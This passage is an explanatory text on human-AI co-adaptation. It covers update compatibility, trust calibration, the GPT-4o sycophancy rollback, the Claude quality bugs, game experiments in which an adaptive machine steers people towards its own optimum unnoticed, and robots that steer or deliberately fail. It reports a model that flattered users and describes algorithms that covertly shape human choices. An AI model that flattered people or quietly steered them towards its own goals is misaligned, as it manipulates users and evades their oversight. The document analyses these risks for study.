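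*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with users' earlier experience. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which crowd workers completed 150 rounds with an AI adviser. In each round, they either followed its recommendation or worked out the answer themselves. The adviser was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern the workers could learn.

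In the 75th round, the researchers replaced the adviser with one that was right 85% of the time. If the new adviser's errors stayed within the old pattern, the workers and the adviser together did better than before. If it also made errors outside that pattern, they did worse, although the adviser itself had improved. Their performance dropped after the update and then levelled off again.

### How a better system can produce worse results

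Suppose a clerk enters 100 invoices a day with an AI system that reads the amounts. The system misreads all 20 handwritten invoices and gets all 80 printed ones right. The clerk has learned this, so she checks every handwritten invoice and accepts the rest. If she makes no mistakes herself, all 100 amounts are right. The developer then releases one of two updates, each 85% accurate:

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
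|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten invoices misread | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Printed invoices misread | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the system | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Correct amounts after the clerk's checks | 100 | 90 | 100 |

With update A, ten wrong amounts get through because they are on invoices the clerk no longer checks. She also wastes time checking 15 handwritten invoices that the system now reads correctly. Update B does no harm, but it saves her no work until she learns which handwritten invoices she can accept.

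Bansal and colleagues measure this difference with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Update A scores 70/80, or 0.875, and update B scores 1. Every case the old version got right counts equally toward the score, whether or not anyone still checks it. If update A's ten new errors were all on large invoices that the clerk always checks, its score would still be 0.875, but no wrong amount would get through.

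The clerk may take a long time to discover the new errors, for the same reason that the tank operator learns little while holding the level steady. Checking five printed invoices at random each day gives the clerk about an even chance of finding an error on the first day. If she checks none, she will learn of the problem only when a supplier complains.

### Penalising new errors

Ordinary training does not protect users from such updates. Bansal and colleagues found low compatibility in three high-stakes classification tasks, even when they had simply trained the new version on more data. Training usually aims to reduce the total number of errors, so it counts a new error no more heavily than an old one. They therefore added a penalty:

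training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

Suppose the developer could also release update C, which makes 17 errors, only two of them on printed invoices. If we simply count errors, update A has a loss of 15 + 10λ and update C a loss of 17 + 2λ. The developer should choose C if λ is above 0.25. C is only 83% accurate, but it leaves the clerk with 98 correct amounts instead of the 90 from A.

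The best value of λ also depends on how long the update will stay in use. If the clerk eventually learns exactly which invoices each version misreads, she will need 15 checks a day with A and 17 with C. Update A might be worth the initial mistakes if it stayed in place for years, but not if the developer replaced it every month.

Users also differ in which errors affect them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user. One test used groups in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, in place of users. Choosing the best method for each group improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the gain varied widely, and some methods made the trade-off worse for some groups. These were simulations, so they do not show how much real people would benefit.

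### When an adviser gets worse

A drop in accuracy is more dangerous than an incompatible improvement, because even a user who knows the old error pattern perfectly may have no cases left in which it is safe to rely on the system. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which 100 people completed 30 trials, each time choosing a move, seeing an AI adviser's suggestion and then making a final choice. For one group, the adviser's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th trial.

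In the ten trials before the advice got worse, about 70% of this group's final moves were good. The share fell to 21% in the next five trials and rose to 33% in the last five. The players' first choices, made without advice, showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline. Of 48 players who had done reasonably well before the change, only four returned to 90% of their earlier performance. But good advice had contributed to that earlier performance, so even a player who noticed the change at once and ignored all further advice might not have reached 90% of it on her own.

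Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed data from three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right about the next one. The adviser's accuracy changed without warning, in one condition from 90% to 30% and back. The students' estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The estimates also depended heavily on whether the adviser's latest answer had been right.

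In seven of the eight conditions, the model that best fitted the estimates contained two delta rules, one with a low learning rate and one with a high one. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35 and the average threshold was 0.31. For someone who starts by expecting 90% accuracy, these values give:

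| Adviser's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Wrong again | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Two errors in a row make the person's confidence fall sharply, but a single correct answer restores it. The slow estimate takes about 23 answers to move halfway to a new level of accuracy. A person can therefore overreact to a short run of errors and still be slow to accept a lasting change. However, among students whose data clearly favoured one model, 7% to 47%, depending on the condition, were best fitted by a model that never updates its estimate.

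Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, found even less adjustment. Eighty people judged whether images contained more orange or blue pixels, with help from an adviser whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Although participants learned the correct answer after every trial, their trust ratings stayed about the same, and the group that began with the accurate adviser trusted it more throughout.

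Both groups' performance changed with the adviser's accuracy, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as complacency. However, the images were 51% one colour and 49% the other. If people could hardly see the difference, it made sense to follow even an adviser that was right 60% of the time. The trust ratings are better evidence that people didn't notice the change, although "I can trust the automated system" is vaguer than the estimate the students gave about the next ship.

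People who ask a language model for advice get little feedback on whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answers soon learned how far to rely on a model. They probably needed those answers to learn this, since they showed no sign of finding correct advice more persuasive than wrong advice. Someone who asks about a career or a pension may wait years for comparable feedback, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times.

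### Silent and announced updates

An announcement could partly replace this feedback, because people are poor at noticing an update by themselves. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War using face recognition. Each of eight searches randomly used a model from 2017 or one from 2021. The older model returned 378 possible matches on average, and the newer one returned 20. After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

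Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, no better than guessing. They tended to answer "different" whether the model had changed (57% of cases) or not (62%). This tendency explains why Mohanty and colleagues report that participants recognised a change more often than they recognised that nothing had changed (57% against 38%). Most searches also used a new photograph, so participants could not easily separate a change of model from a change of photograph. With only eight searches, they had little time to form expectations that an update could violate.

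They did behave differently with the newer model, spending about 17 seconds less on each search and looking through fewer results. They also rated it as more accurate, although they did not know which model they were using. Like the operators in the tracking experiments, they adjusted to a change they could not report.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the newer, better model hardly improved people's results. Participants identified 63% of the correct matches in its search results and 56% of those in the older model's. This comparison leaves out correct matches that the models never retrieved. In a separate benchmark, the newer model retrieved 76% of all correct matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying these figures suggests that participants found very roughly 48% of all correct matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one, a much larger gain.

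In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs knew that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. But they developed conflicting theories of what had changed. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and one suspected that the new model could read text in the pictures. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for this difficulty in understanding what an update has changed.

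A notice that the system has changed, with no further detail, can therefore prompt users to look for differences without telling them where to look. It may also affect their trust in ways that have little to do with accuracy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that even a minimal notice can help restore trust after failures, and that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. Restored trust is useful only if the update fixed the problem. A notice that the new version sometimes misreads printed invoices would help the clerk more, but the developer can write it only after testing the system on invoices like hers.

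### Changes in deployed language models

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. By 27 April, the company had seen enough of this behavior to change the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

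Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the more positive results. Users may enjoy flattery and rate it highly, so tests of what they liked could not reveal the problem. It became obvious within days of the version's release to all users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

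Anthropic took much longer to confirm problems with its Claude models later that year. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users complained in August and early September of worse or inconsistent answers, which at first looked like normal variation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the causes included requests sent to the wrong servers and faults that put odd characters or broken code into answers. The system that served the models had changed, although Anthropic had not released a worse model.

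The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two of the bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and a larger share from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had found the causes, and it declared the incident resolved five days later. Willison also quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand.

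A user could hardly have confirmed such a bug alone. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally poor, and a bug affects 2% of requests at random and spoils half of them. The share of poor answers rises from 5% to 5.9%. Someone who makes 50 requests a day would need about 47 days before the extra poor answers stood out from ordinary variation by two standard deviations, which is longer than the 30 days the bug in Sonnet 4 lasted.

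The developer has far more data but needs a reliable way to recognise poor answers. If a bug repeatedly affects the same few people, they will notice it quickly, but everyone else will disagree with them.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

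| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so two programmers using the same version could have very different experiences. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with when people used the program and which features they relied on. Nolan reported on the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). By then Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the bug, but it introduced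 the third change on 16 April. A user who tested the program on 15 April might have concluded that the complaints were unfounded.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its staff often used a different build, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most command-line sessions. After engineers began looking for the bug, they took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set showed a 3% drop on one test. A programmer whose tasks normally succeed 80% of the time would need about 1,500 comparable tasks before the change and 1,500 after it to distinguish a three-point drop from chance.

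The first of the three changes also shows that announcing a change may not be enough. Anthropic explained the lower default in a message inside the program, and users could switch back to the old setting. After complaints, the company made the setting easier to see, but most users still kept the new default. They may have preferred faster answers, ignored the message or failed to connect it with the mistakes they saw.

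Developers can reduce the need to relearn a system by keeping the old version available for a while. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) recommends this after studying Reddit discussions about model releases. Users in those discussions treated a release as a change to a familiar system, not just a technical upgrade. People who post on Reddit may feel more strongly than others, but the old version is also useful to people who have no attachment to it. They can give both versions the same task to check whether a worse result comes from a change in the system or from a harder task.

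### Memory and continued training

This comparison works best for systems with fixed versions. Their parameters stay the same between releases, and the developer can test an update against the old version or withdraw it. The Claude bugs show that behaviour can still change under the same version name, because the settings, instructions and servers around the model can change.

Some products also store information about a user and draw on it in later conversations. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its answers change with the stored information, which the user may be unable to see. Two colleagues may get different answers to the same question, so one cannot rely on the other's experience. Restoring an earlier model would not by itself erase that information. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

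With continued training, a system's parameters change as new data arrive. The GPT-4o update was partly an example, because OpenAI had trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it reached users in a single release that the company could reverse. If a system retrained every day, users would have no single large change to notice. Suppose each day's version still got right 99.9% of the cases that the previous day's version got right. If the lost cases were never recovered, only 69% of the original correct cases would remain after a year. The developer would therefore have to compare each new version with the one that users had learned, as well as with the previous day's. A machine that also adapts to one person's behaviour during use adds the problem of co-adaptation.

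### Rules on changes after release

Regulators have dealt with such changes mainly by asking developers to plan them. The US Food and Drug Administration allows the maker of an AI-enabled medical device to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without the new application that a significant change would otherwise generally need. The agency's guidance also recommends that makers tell users about changes through the device's labelling.

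The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must also monitor the system in use and reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training. Many of these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them.

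General-purpose chatbots and programming assistants usually fall outside both sets of requirements, although the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. Neither the FDA's plans nor the Act requires a developer to publish a compatibility score.

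## People and learning algorithms in a shared cost game

In co-adaptation, how the machine changes depends on what its user does while she is still learning to use it. A chatbot user, by contrast, may have weeks between updates to relearn the program, and how she relearns it has little effect on the next version.

An operator who estimates the village's demand for water can choose her learning rate from the size of the drift and the noise, because the village does not react to her estimates. With two learners, each is part of the other's changing world. When the operator and an adaptive controller both made up for the limescale in the valve, for example, their corrections overshot. If each corrects a share of the tank's error every minute, the result is:

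next error = (1 − operator's share − controller's share) × error

If the operator and the controller each corrected the whole error, the level would swing equally far above and below the target forever. The operator's best share of the correction is whatever the controller doesn't correct, so she can't choose it without knowing how the controller learns.

The operator and the controller have the same target, but game theory also covers players with different goals and predicts where two learners are likely to settle.

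### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested such predictions in a very simple game. Chasnov and colleagues (2025) later published the work in the journal *Scientific Reports*. A person moves a cursor left or right, which sets her action h between −1 and 1, while an algorithm sets the machine's action m. The height of a bar on the screen shows her current cost, and her only instruction is to keep the bar as small as possible. She cannot see m. The costs are:

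person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero when both actions are zero, so their goals partly conflict.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions at which neither player can reduce its own cost by changing only its own action. To find it, we take the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's action and set it to zero:

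h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0
m − h = 0

The second equation gives m = h, and the first then gives h = −0.2.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads. The leader chooses an action knowing that the other player will answer with its own best action. The machine's best answer to any h is m = h, so if the person leads, her cost becomes:

person's cost = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

This is smallest at h = 0.2, where she pays 0.080 instead of the 0.144 she pays at the Nash equilibrium.

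Suppose a person at the Nash equilibrium moves the cursor from −0.2 to 0.2. Her cost rises from 0.144 to 0.224 if the machine stays where it is, but falls to 0.080 if the machine follows her.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
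| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### How fast the machine follows

In the first experiment, 20 people recruited online each played 14 trials of 40 seconds. The machine moved towards its own best answer 60 times a second:

new m = m − learning rate × (m − h)

Each person played twice at each of seven learning rates from 0 to 1, in random order. At a rate of 0, Chasnov and colleagues fixed m at its Nash value of −0.2. At 0.003, the machine closes about a sixth of the gap between m and h in a second. At 0.03 it closes 84%, and at 1 it copies the person at once.

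As the machine's learning rate rose, people's typical actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. With the motionless machine, their actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg value but not from the Nash value (P = 0.20). With the fastest machine, they differed significantly from the Nash value but not from the Stackelberg value (P = 0.49). The average was also close to the prediction in both conditions, which matters because a nonsignificant difference does not prove that two values are equal. The published tests on the machine's actions add little evidence, because the machine was either fixed at −0.2 or copying the person.

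The shift also suggests that people learned by judging each movement by what the bar did next, including the part caused by the machine. If they had adjusted h only according to the effect it would have with m held still, both players would have settled at the Nash equilibrium at any speed, because speed doesn't change the point at which neither player can lower its cost by moving alone. A simulated player that tried small movements and compared the resulting costs reproduced the shift.

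This can be made more precise. If a person waits for the machine to make up a share q of each small movement before she judges the result, play should settle at:

h = (22q − 10) / (50 + 10q)

This gives the Nash value when q is 0 and the Stackelberg value when q is 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the machine makes up about 45% of the gap in one second. A person who judges each movement after a second should then settle almost exactly at the machine's optimum of zero. A machine that learns at a moderate speed can therefore end up very near its optimum, to the person's disadvantage, even though its algorithm is not designed to influence her.

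### A display that assumes a still machine

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found this pattern in a similar game, in which each player chose one or two actions. The machine's cost was lowest, and close to zero, at the middle learning rate of 0.01. As in the original game, the machine's optimum lay halfway between the two equilibria, so a middle learning rate would not necessarily favour the machine in other games.

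The main question was whether people do better with more information. In one version, a circle showed only the person's current cost. In another, a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor also showed the cost at nearby positions. Thirty people played each version. As the machine's learning rate increased, outcomes moved from Nash towards Stackelberg with both displays, but the grid shifted them back towards Nash. At the middle learning rate, people with the grid also had higher costs than the trend would suggest.

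The grid was accurate only while the machine's action stayed the same, because the program calculated each dot's cost with that action fixed at its present value. The light dots, which marked low costs, therefore led towards the Nash equilibrium. By the time a person reached them, a fast machine had changed its action and the colours had changed too. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid mainly when the machine was slow, because the grid's predictions were then accurate. A display that shows a pilot how the aircraft would respond if the controller stopped adapting could mislead the pilot in the same way.

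The sampling rate may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The program took 60 samples a second with the circle but 24 with the grid. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, the same learning rate made it adapt more slowly with the grid. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would have closed 21% of the gap in a second with the grid, compared with 45% with the circle. Slower machines push play towards the Nash equilibrium. Only the motionless machine and the one that copied people immediately would have behaved almost identically in the two versions.

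### A machine that models the person

Chasnov and colleagues then gave the machine a policy, a rule that sets its action from the person's:

m = L × h + constant

In the second experiment, another 20 people played ten pairs of 20-second trials. The two trials in a pair differed only in the constant, and the machine compared the person's typical actions in them. If m rose by 0.1 and she moved 0.02 to the left, for example, the machine estimated the slope of her policy at −0.2. It then chose the L that would be best if she kept that policy:

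new L = (1 − 2 × slope) / (1 − slope)

The machine starts with L = 1, and the person's best policy then has a slope of −0.2, so the new L is about 1.17. If she kept her policy, the machine's cost would fall from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But she changes her policy in response to the new L, and once she has found her new best action, the machine's cost is about 0.031.

Repeating this brings L to about 1.35 and the slope to about −0.54. Economists call the result a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each player correctly estimates the other's policy and uses the best policy given that estimate. But the machine's cost has more than doubled, to 0.043, while the person's has fallen from 0.080 to 0.060.

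The participants behaved much as predicted. By the last pair of trials, the slopes of both policies differed significantly from their Stackelberg values but not from the predicted end point. The actions had also moved, but they still differed from the predicted end point (P = 0.02). The machine's estimates of people's policies did not differ significantly from the theoretical ones at any stage. The machine did worse despite these accurate estimates because it calculated each change to its own policy as if the person would not react.

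### A machine that steers

The algorithm in the third experiment adjusted L without estimating the person's policy. The machine tried two slightly different values of L in a pair of trials, compared its own cost in the two, and moved L in the direction that lowered its cost. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, which gave people time to adapt to each value, so the measured costs included the effect of that adaptation. The second algorithm had not accounted for this effect.

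Against a machine that plays m = L × h, the person's best action is:

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

The machine can't set h directly, but by changing L it can choose where her bar will be shortest:

| L | Person's best h | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.093 | 0.005 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

With L at 5/11, any movement away from zero makes the bar taller, so a person who follows her instructions stays at zero. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a policy instead of a single action, and chooses it so that the follower's best response is the one the leader prefers.

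Over ten pairs of trials, people's actions moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. Neither the people's final actions (P = 0.07) nor the machine's (P = 0.06) differed significantly from that optimum, and neither did the machine's final cost (P = 0.07). The final slopes of both policies did differ from their predicted values (P = 0.01). This may be partly because ten pairs were too few for the machine to reach its target. Even with perfect measurements, its rule would have brought L down only to about 0.47 by the tenth pair, compared with a target of 0.45.

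These results are good evidence that the machine moved people far in the intended direction, but weaker evidence that they reached its optimum exactly. On average, their final actions were still about 0.7 standard deviations from that optimum. Chasnov and colleagues describe 20 participants, but their published test values fit a sample of about ten, and a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance in a sample that small.

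Variations of the experiment support the main finding. The machine also brought people to its optimum when it started with L = 0 instead of L = 1. In another variation, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine nine different optima in turn, and people's actions moved to each of them. All three experiments produced similar shifts when the researchers replaced the quadratic costs with non-quadratic ones.

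### Performing well without determining the outcome

In each trial of the third experiment, people found roughly the shortest bar that the machine's policy allowed. By the measures used in tracking experiments, such as average error, they were skilled controllers throughout, but the machine's algorithm determined which outcome they reached.

They also had little chance of noticing. The bar's height was the square root of the cost, so the shortest possible bar grew by less than 10% over the whole experiment, or about 1% from one pair of trials to the next. A sudden jump of 10% might have been visible, but a person watching only her own cost could hardly distinguish this slow rise from the effects of her own imprecision. Nothing on the screen showed that the machine had a goal.

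Whether the person lost also depends on the point of comparison. At the machine's optimum, her cost is 0.096, which is more than the 0.080 at the start but much less than the 0.144 it would be at the Nash equilibrium. Someone who compared the final machine with one that never adapted could reasonably conclude that it had helped her.

She could have resisted by adapting less. If she had found h = 0.2 in the first trial and then kept it there however the bar changed, the machine's cost would have been lowest at L = 1. Its rule would have kept L there, and her cost would have stayed at 0.080. The machine can steer her only because she responds to each small change in its policy. To resist, she would have to know that the machine is learning from her and tolerate bars slightly taller than necessary. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person who reasoned about the machine's learning could reduce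 its advantage, but a more sophisticated machine could then account for that reasoning, and so on without end. They did not see people reason this way.

An organisation therefore can't tell from people's performance alone whether they still control such a system. It would also have to record the machine's policy over time and check what they could have achieved if the policy had stayed the same.

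### Robots that estimate how willing people are to adapt

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot arm that a person directs with a joystick to clear bottles from a table. The person may steer towards the left bottle when the right one is a better choice, for instance if the left one is too heavy. A conventional assistant works out which bottle she is aiming for and helps her reach it. The robot in this study instead uses a model in which she may change her mind or stubbornly keep to her choice.

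In the model, if the robot visibly heads for the right bottle, the person switches to that goal at each step with a probability called her adaptability. Otherwise she keeps her own goal. The robot starts out uncertain about her goal and her adaptability, and updates its estimates from her joystick input. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to an adaptability of 0.8 and one of 0.2. If she resists once by keeping her own goal, the probability that her adaptability is 0.8 falls from 50% to 20%. If she resists again, it falls to 6%.

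The robot also loses points for every step on which the two disagree. Suppose the right bottle is worth 10 points, the left one is worth 6, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1. An adaptable person gives way after 1.25 steps on average, so insisting on the right bottle earns 8.75 points. A stubborn one takes five steps, so insisting earns only 5 points, and the robot should go along with her choice.

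Without the penalty, the robot would always go to the right bottle, because the joystick only sends signals and the robot alone moves the arm. The person's influence therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which the designer chooses. In the shared cost game, by contrast, the person's action always directly affected the outcome.

In an experiment with 51 people, this robot improved the team's performance compared with one that simply followed the participant's preference, and participants still trusted it. The overview *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results for handling objects together, moving past each other and sharing control of a robot arm, with trust ratings comparable to those for robots that only adapted to the person. These robots steer people too, but towards a goal that is better for the shared task, at least if the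 designer has judged the task correctly. If users had a good reason to prefer the left bottle, and the robot's model did not include that reason, the same method would steer the more flexible users away from a correct decision.

### A robot that fails on purpose

A robot can also change people's behaviour by showing them what it cannot do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 60 people clear a table with a robot three times. The robot could not lift the farther bottle while it was full of water, and it might knock over a bin when it reached for the nearer one. Participants knew neither fact. The team's score was the number of objects in the bins:

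| Robot's action | Person clears cups only | Also moves the bin | Also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the robot's model, a person who sees an action go wrong has a 90% chance of learning the best response to that action, but learns nothing about other actions. If the robot tries for both bottles every time, the team's expected score is 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, or about 7.6 in total. If it always picks up the nearer bottle, the expected total is about 6.8. With only two rounds left, picking up the nearer bottle would be slightly better (3.8 against 3.6). The robot accepts a failure in the first of three rounds because enough rounds remain for the team to benefit from what the person learns. This resembles probing in dual control, except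 that the person learns about the machine.

Teams with this robot scored 42% more than teams whose robot assumed that one experience would teach people everything, or 52% more in the version where the experimenter told the robot whether the person had learned. The robot that made this assumption first picked up the nearer bottle and then tried for both bottles, although six of the ten participants in one group had not realised that the farther bottle needed emptying.

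Participants learned more slowly than the model assumed. After one failure, 73% knew the best response, rather than the assumed 90%, though all of them knew it by the third round. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, telling people to empty the bottle. A deliberate failure makes more sense when the machine can't explain itself or people wouldn't believe the explanation.

### When both partners keep changing their minds

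In these experiments, the robot had information that identified the best outcome. But many shared tasks have several equally good solutions, and the difficulty is agreeing on one. For example, two people who meet in a corridor may both step to the same side of it, and they can repeat the mistake several times if both correct it at once.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, studied mutual adaptation in a version of Overcooked, a video game set in a shared kitchen. Two players must together make one of three salads. Each supplies one ingredient, and they can't discuss which salad to make. If each player switches to the salad the other chose last time, they can keep swapping choices forever. Several existing AI agents kept switching between recipes when their partners were also adapting.

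Two adaptive agents trained together tend to develop private conventions that fail with a new partner, so joint training does not reliably solve this problem. Biswas and colleagues instead trained agents in stages. They began with simple agents that did not adapt, then trained a second group to work with them. The second group learned to wait until the partner's choice was clear. Finally, they froze the second group and trained a third agent to work with it. This agent learned to commit to a recipe first, since its partners would wait and follow.

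The third agent succeeded in 90% of episodes with eight simulated adaptive partners it had not played with before, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) also reports a study in which 25 people played with the agents. Teams succeeded more often with the third agent than with the others, and people found it more responsive.

The method works because one partner leads and the other follows, as in a Stackelberg game, so they no longer correct the same mistake at the same time. It would presumably fail if two leaders chose different salads or two followers both waited. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. The agent therefore relies on people adapting roughly as its training partners did. Because it leads, it may also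 decide which salad they make, which is harmless only if the person has no preference.

### Simple actions, fixed costs and short sessions

The cost-game experiments are unusually exact because the task is simple. In the original game, a person had one action and could search the whole range with a sweep of the mouse. Someone who controls a prosthetic hand, or a cursor whose decoder learns from her muscle signals, has many more possible actions. She may settle on one that is good enough but not the best, and a prediction based on her best response would then fail. Isa and colleagues simulated a game with 64 human actions and 128 machine actions and found the same shift with speed, but their simulated person followed a fixed learning rule.

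Chasnov and colleagues also prescribed the costs and displayed them continuously. Outside the laboratory, people have several goals at once, may disagree with the measure on the screen, and can change what they want. The third algorithm is easier to use elsewhere because it doesn't need to know the person's cost, but she still has to respond consistently to something. Other controllers estimate people's costs from their movements. In one experiment in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a controller's estimate of how much people cared about accuracy levelled off within about 15 seconds after they became active in a tracking task, and dropped again when they became passive. A person's "cost" can therefore depend on how hard she is trying at the time.

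The sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes and paid two dollars. One participant said the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still", so some participants may not have searched hard for the shortest bar. Over weeks of use, people might become suspicious, talk to each other about it or switch the machine off, none of which the game allowed. But the machine would also have weeks to learn about them, and it could change its policy in smaller steps.

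Longer and larger studies are scarce. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 77 reports on people and machines that learn from each other. Several had ten or fewer participants, and researchers used terms such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently, which makes it hard to combine their results.

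## Muscle-controlled cursors whose decoder learns from the user

Someone who controls a cursor with her forearm muscles produces dozens of electrical signals at once, whereas a person in the cost game chose only one or two numbers by moving a mouse. An algorithm called the decoder turns the muscle signals into cursor movement. She sees how far the cursor is from its target and tenses her muscles differently. If the decoder also adjusts itself to reduce that error, she and the decoder are both learning within the same loop.

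Interfaces that read muscle signals are called myoelectric. Many of them, like many brain-computer interfaces, use a linear decoder, which is a table of weights:

cursor velocity = D × muscle signals

With 64 electrodes and two directions of movement, D contains 128 weights. These weights are part of the dynamics of the system the user controls, so when the decoder changes them, the same muscle activity moves the cursor differently.

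### Why decoders adapt

The signals that a decoder reads drift over time and differ between users. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, cites brain implants whose recordings changed within minutes, and others in which the recorded neurons varied from day to day. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* calls long-term stability a considerable challenge because both the device and the user's body change. Engineers also can't judge a decoder well from recordings made before anyone uses it, since people alter their signals once they see the cursor move.

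A fixed decoder also has advantages. Madduri cites a 2009 experiment in which long practice with stable brain signals and a fixed decoder produced a skill that subjects could recall quickly each day, much like savings in the reaching experiments. But learning an unfamiliar interface can take hours or days, and users may give up first. More than 40% of people with powered upper-limb prostheses abandon them, partly because they are hard to use. Even with an adaptive decoder, 22% of the 168 newcomers in one study never gained efficient control of an interface that read brain waves through the scalp.

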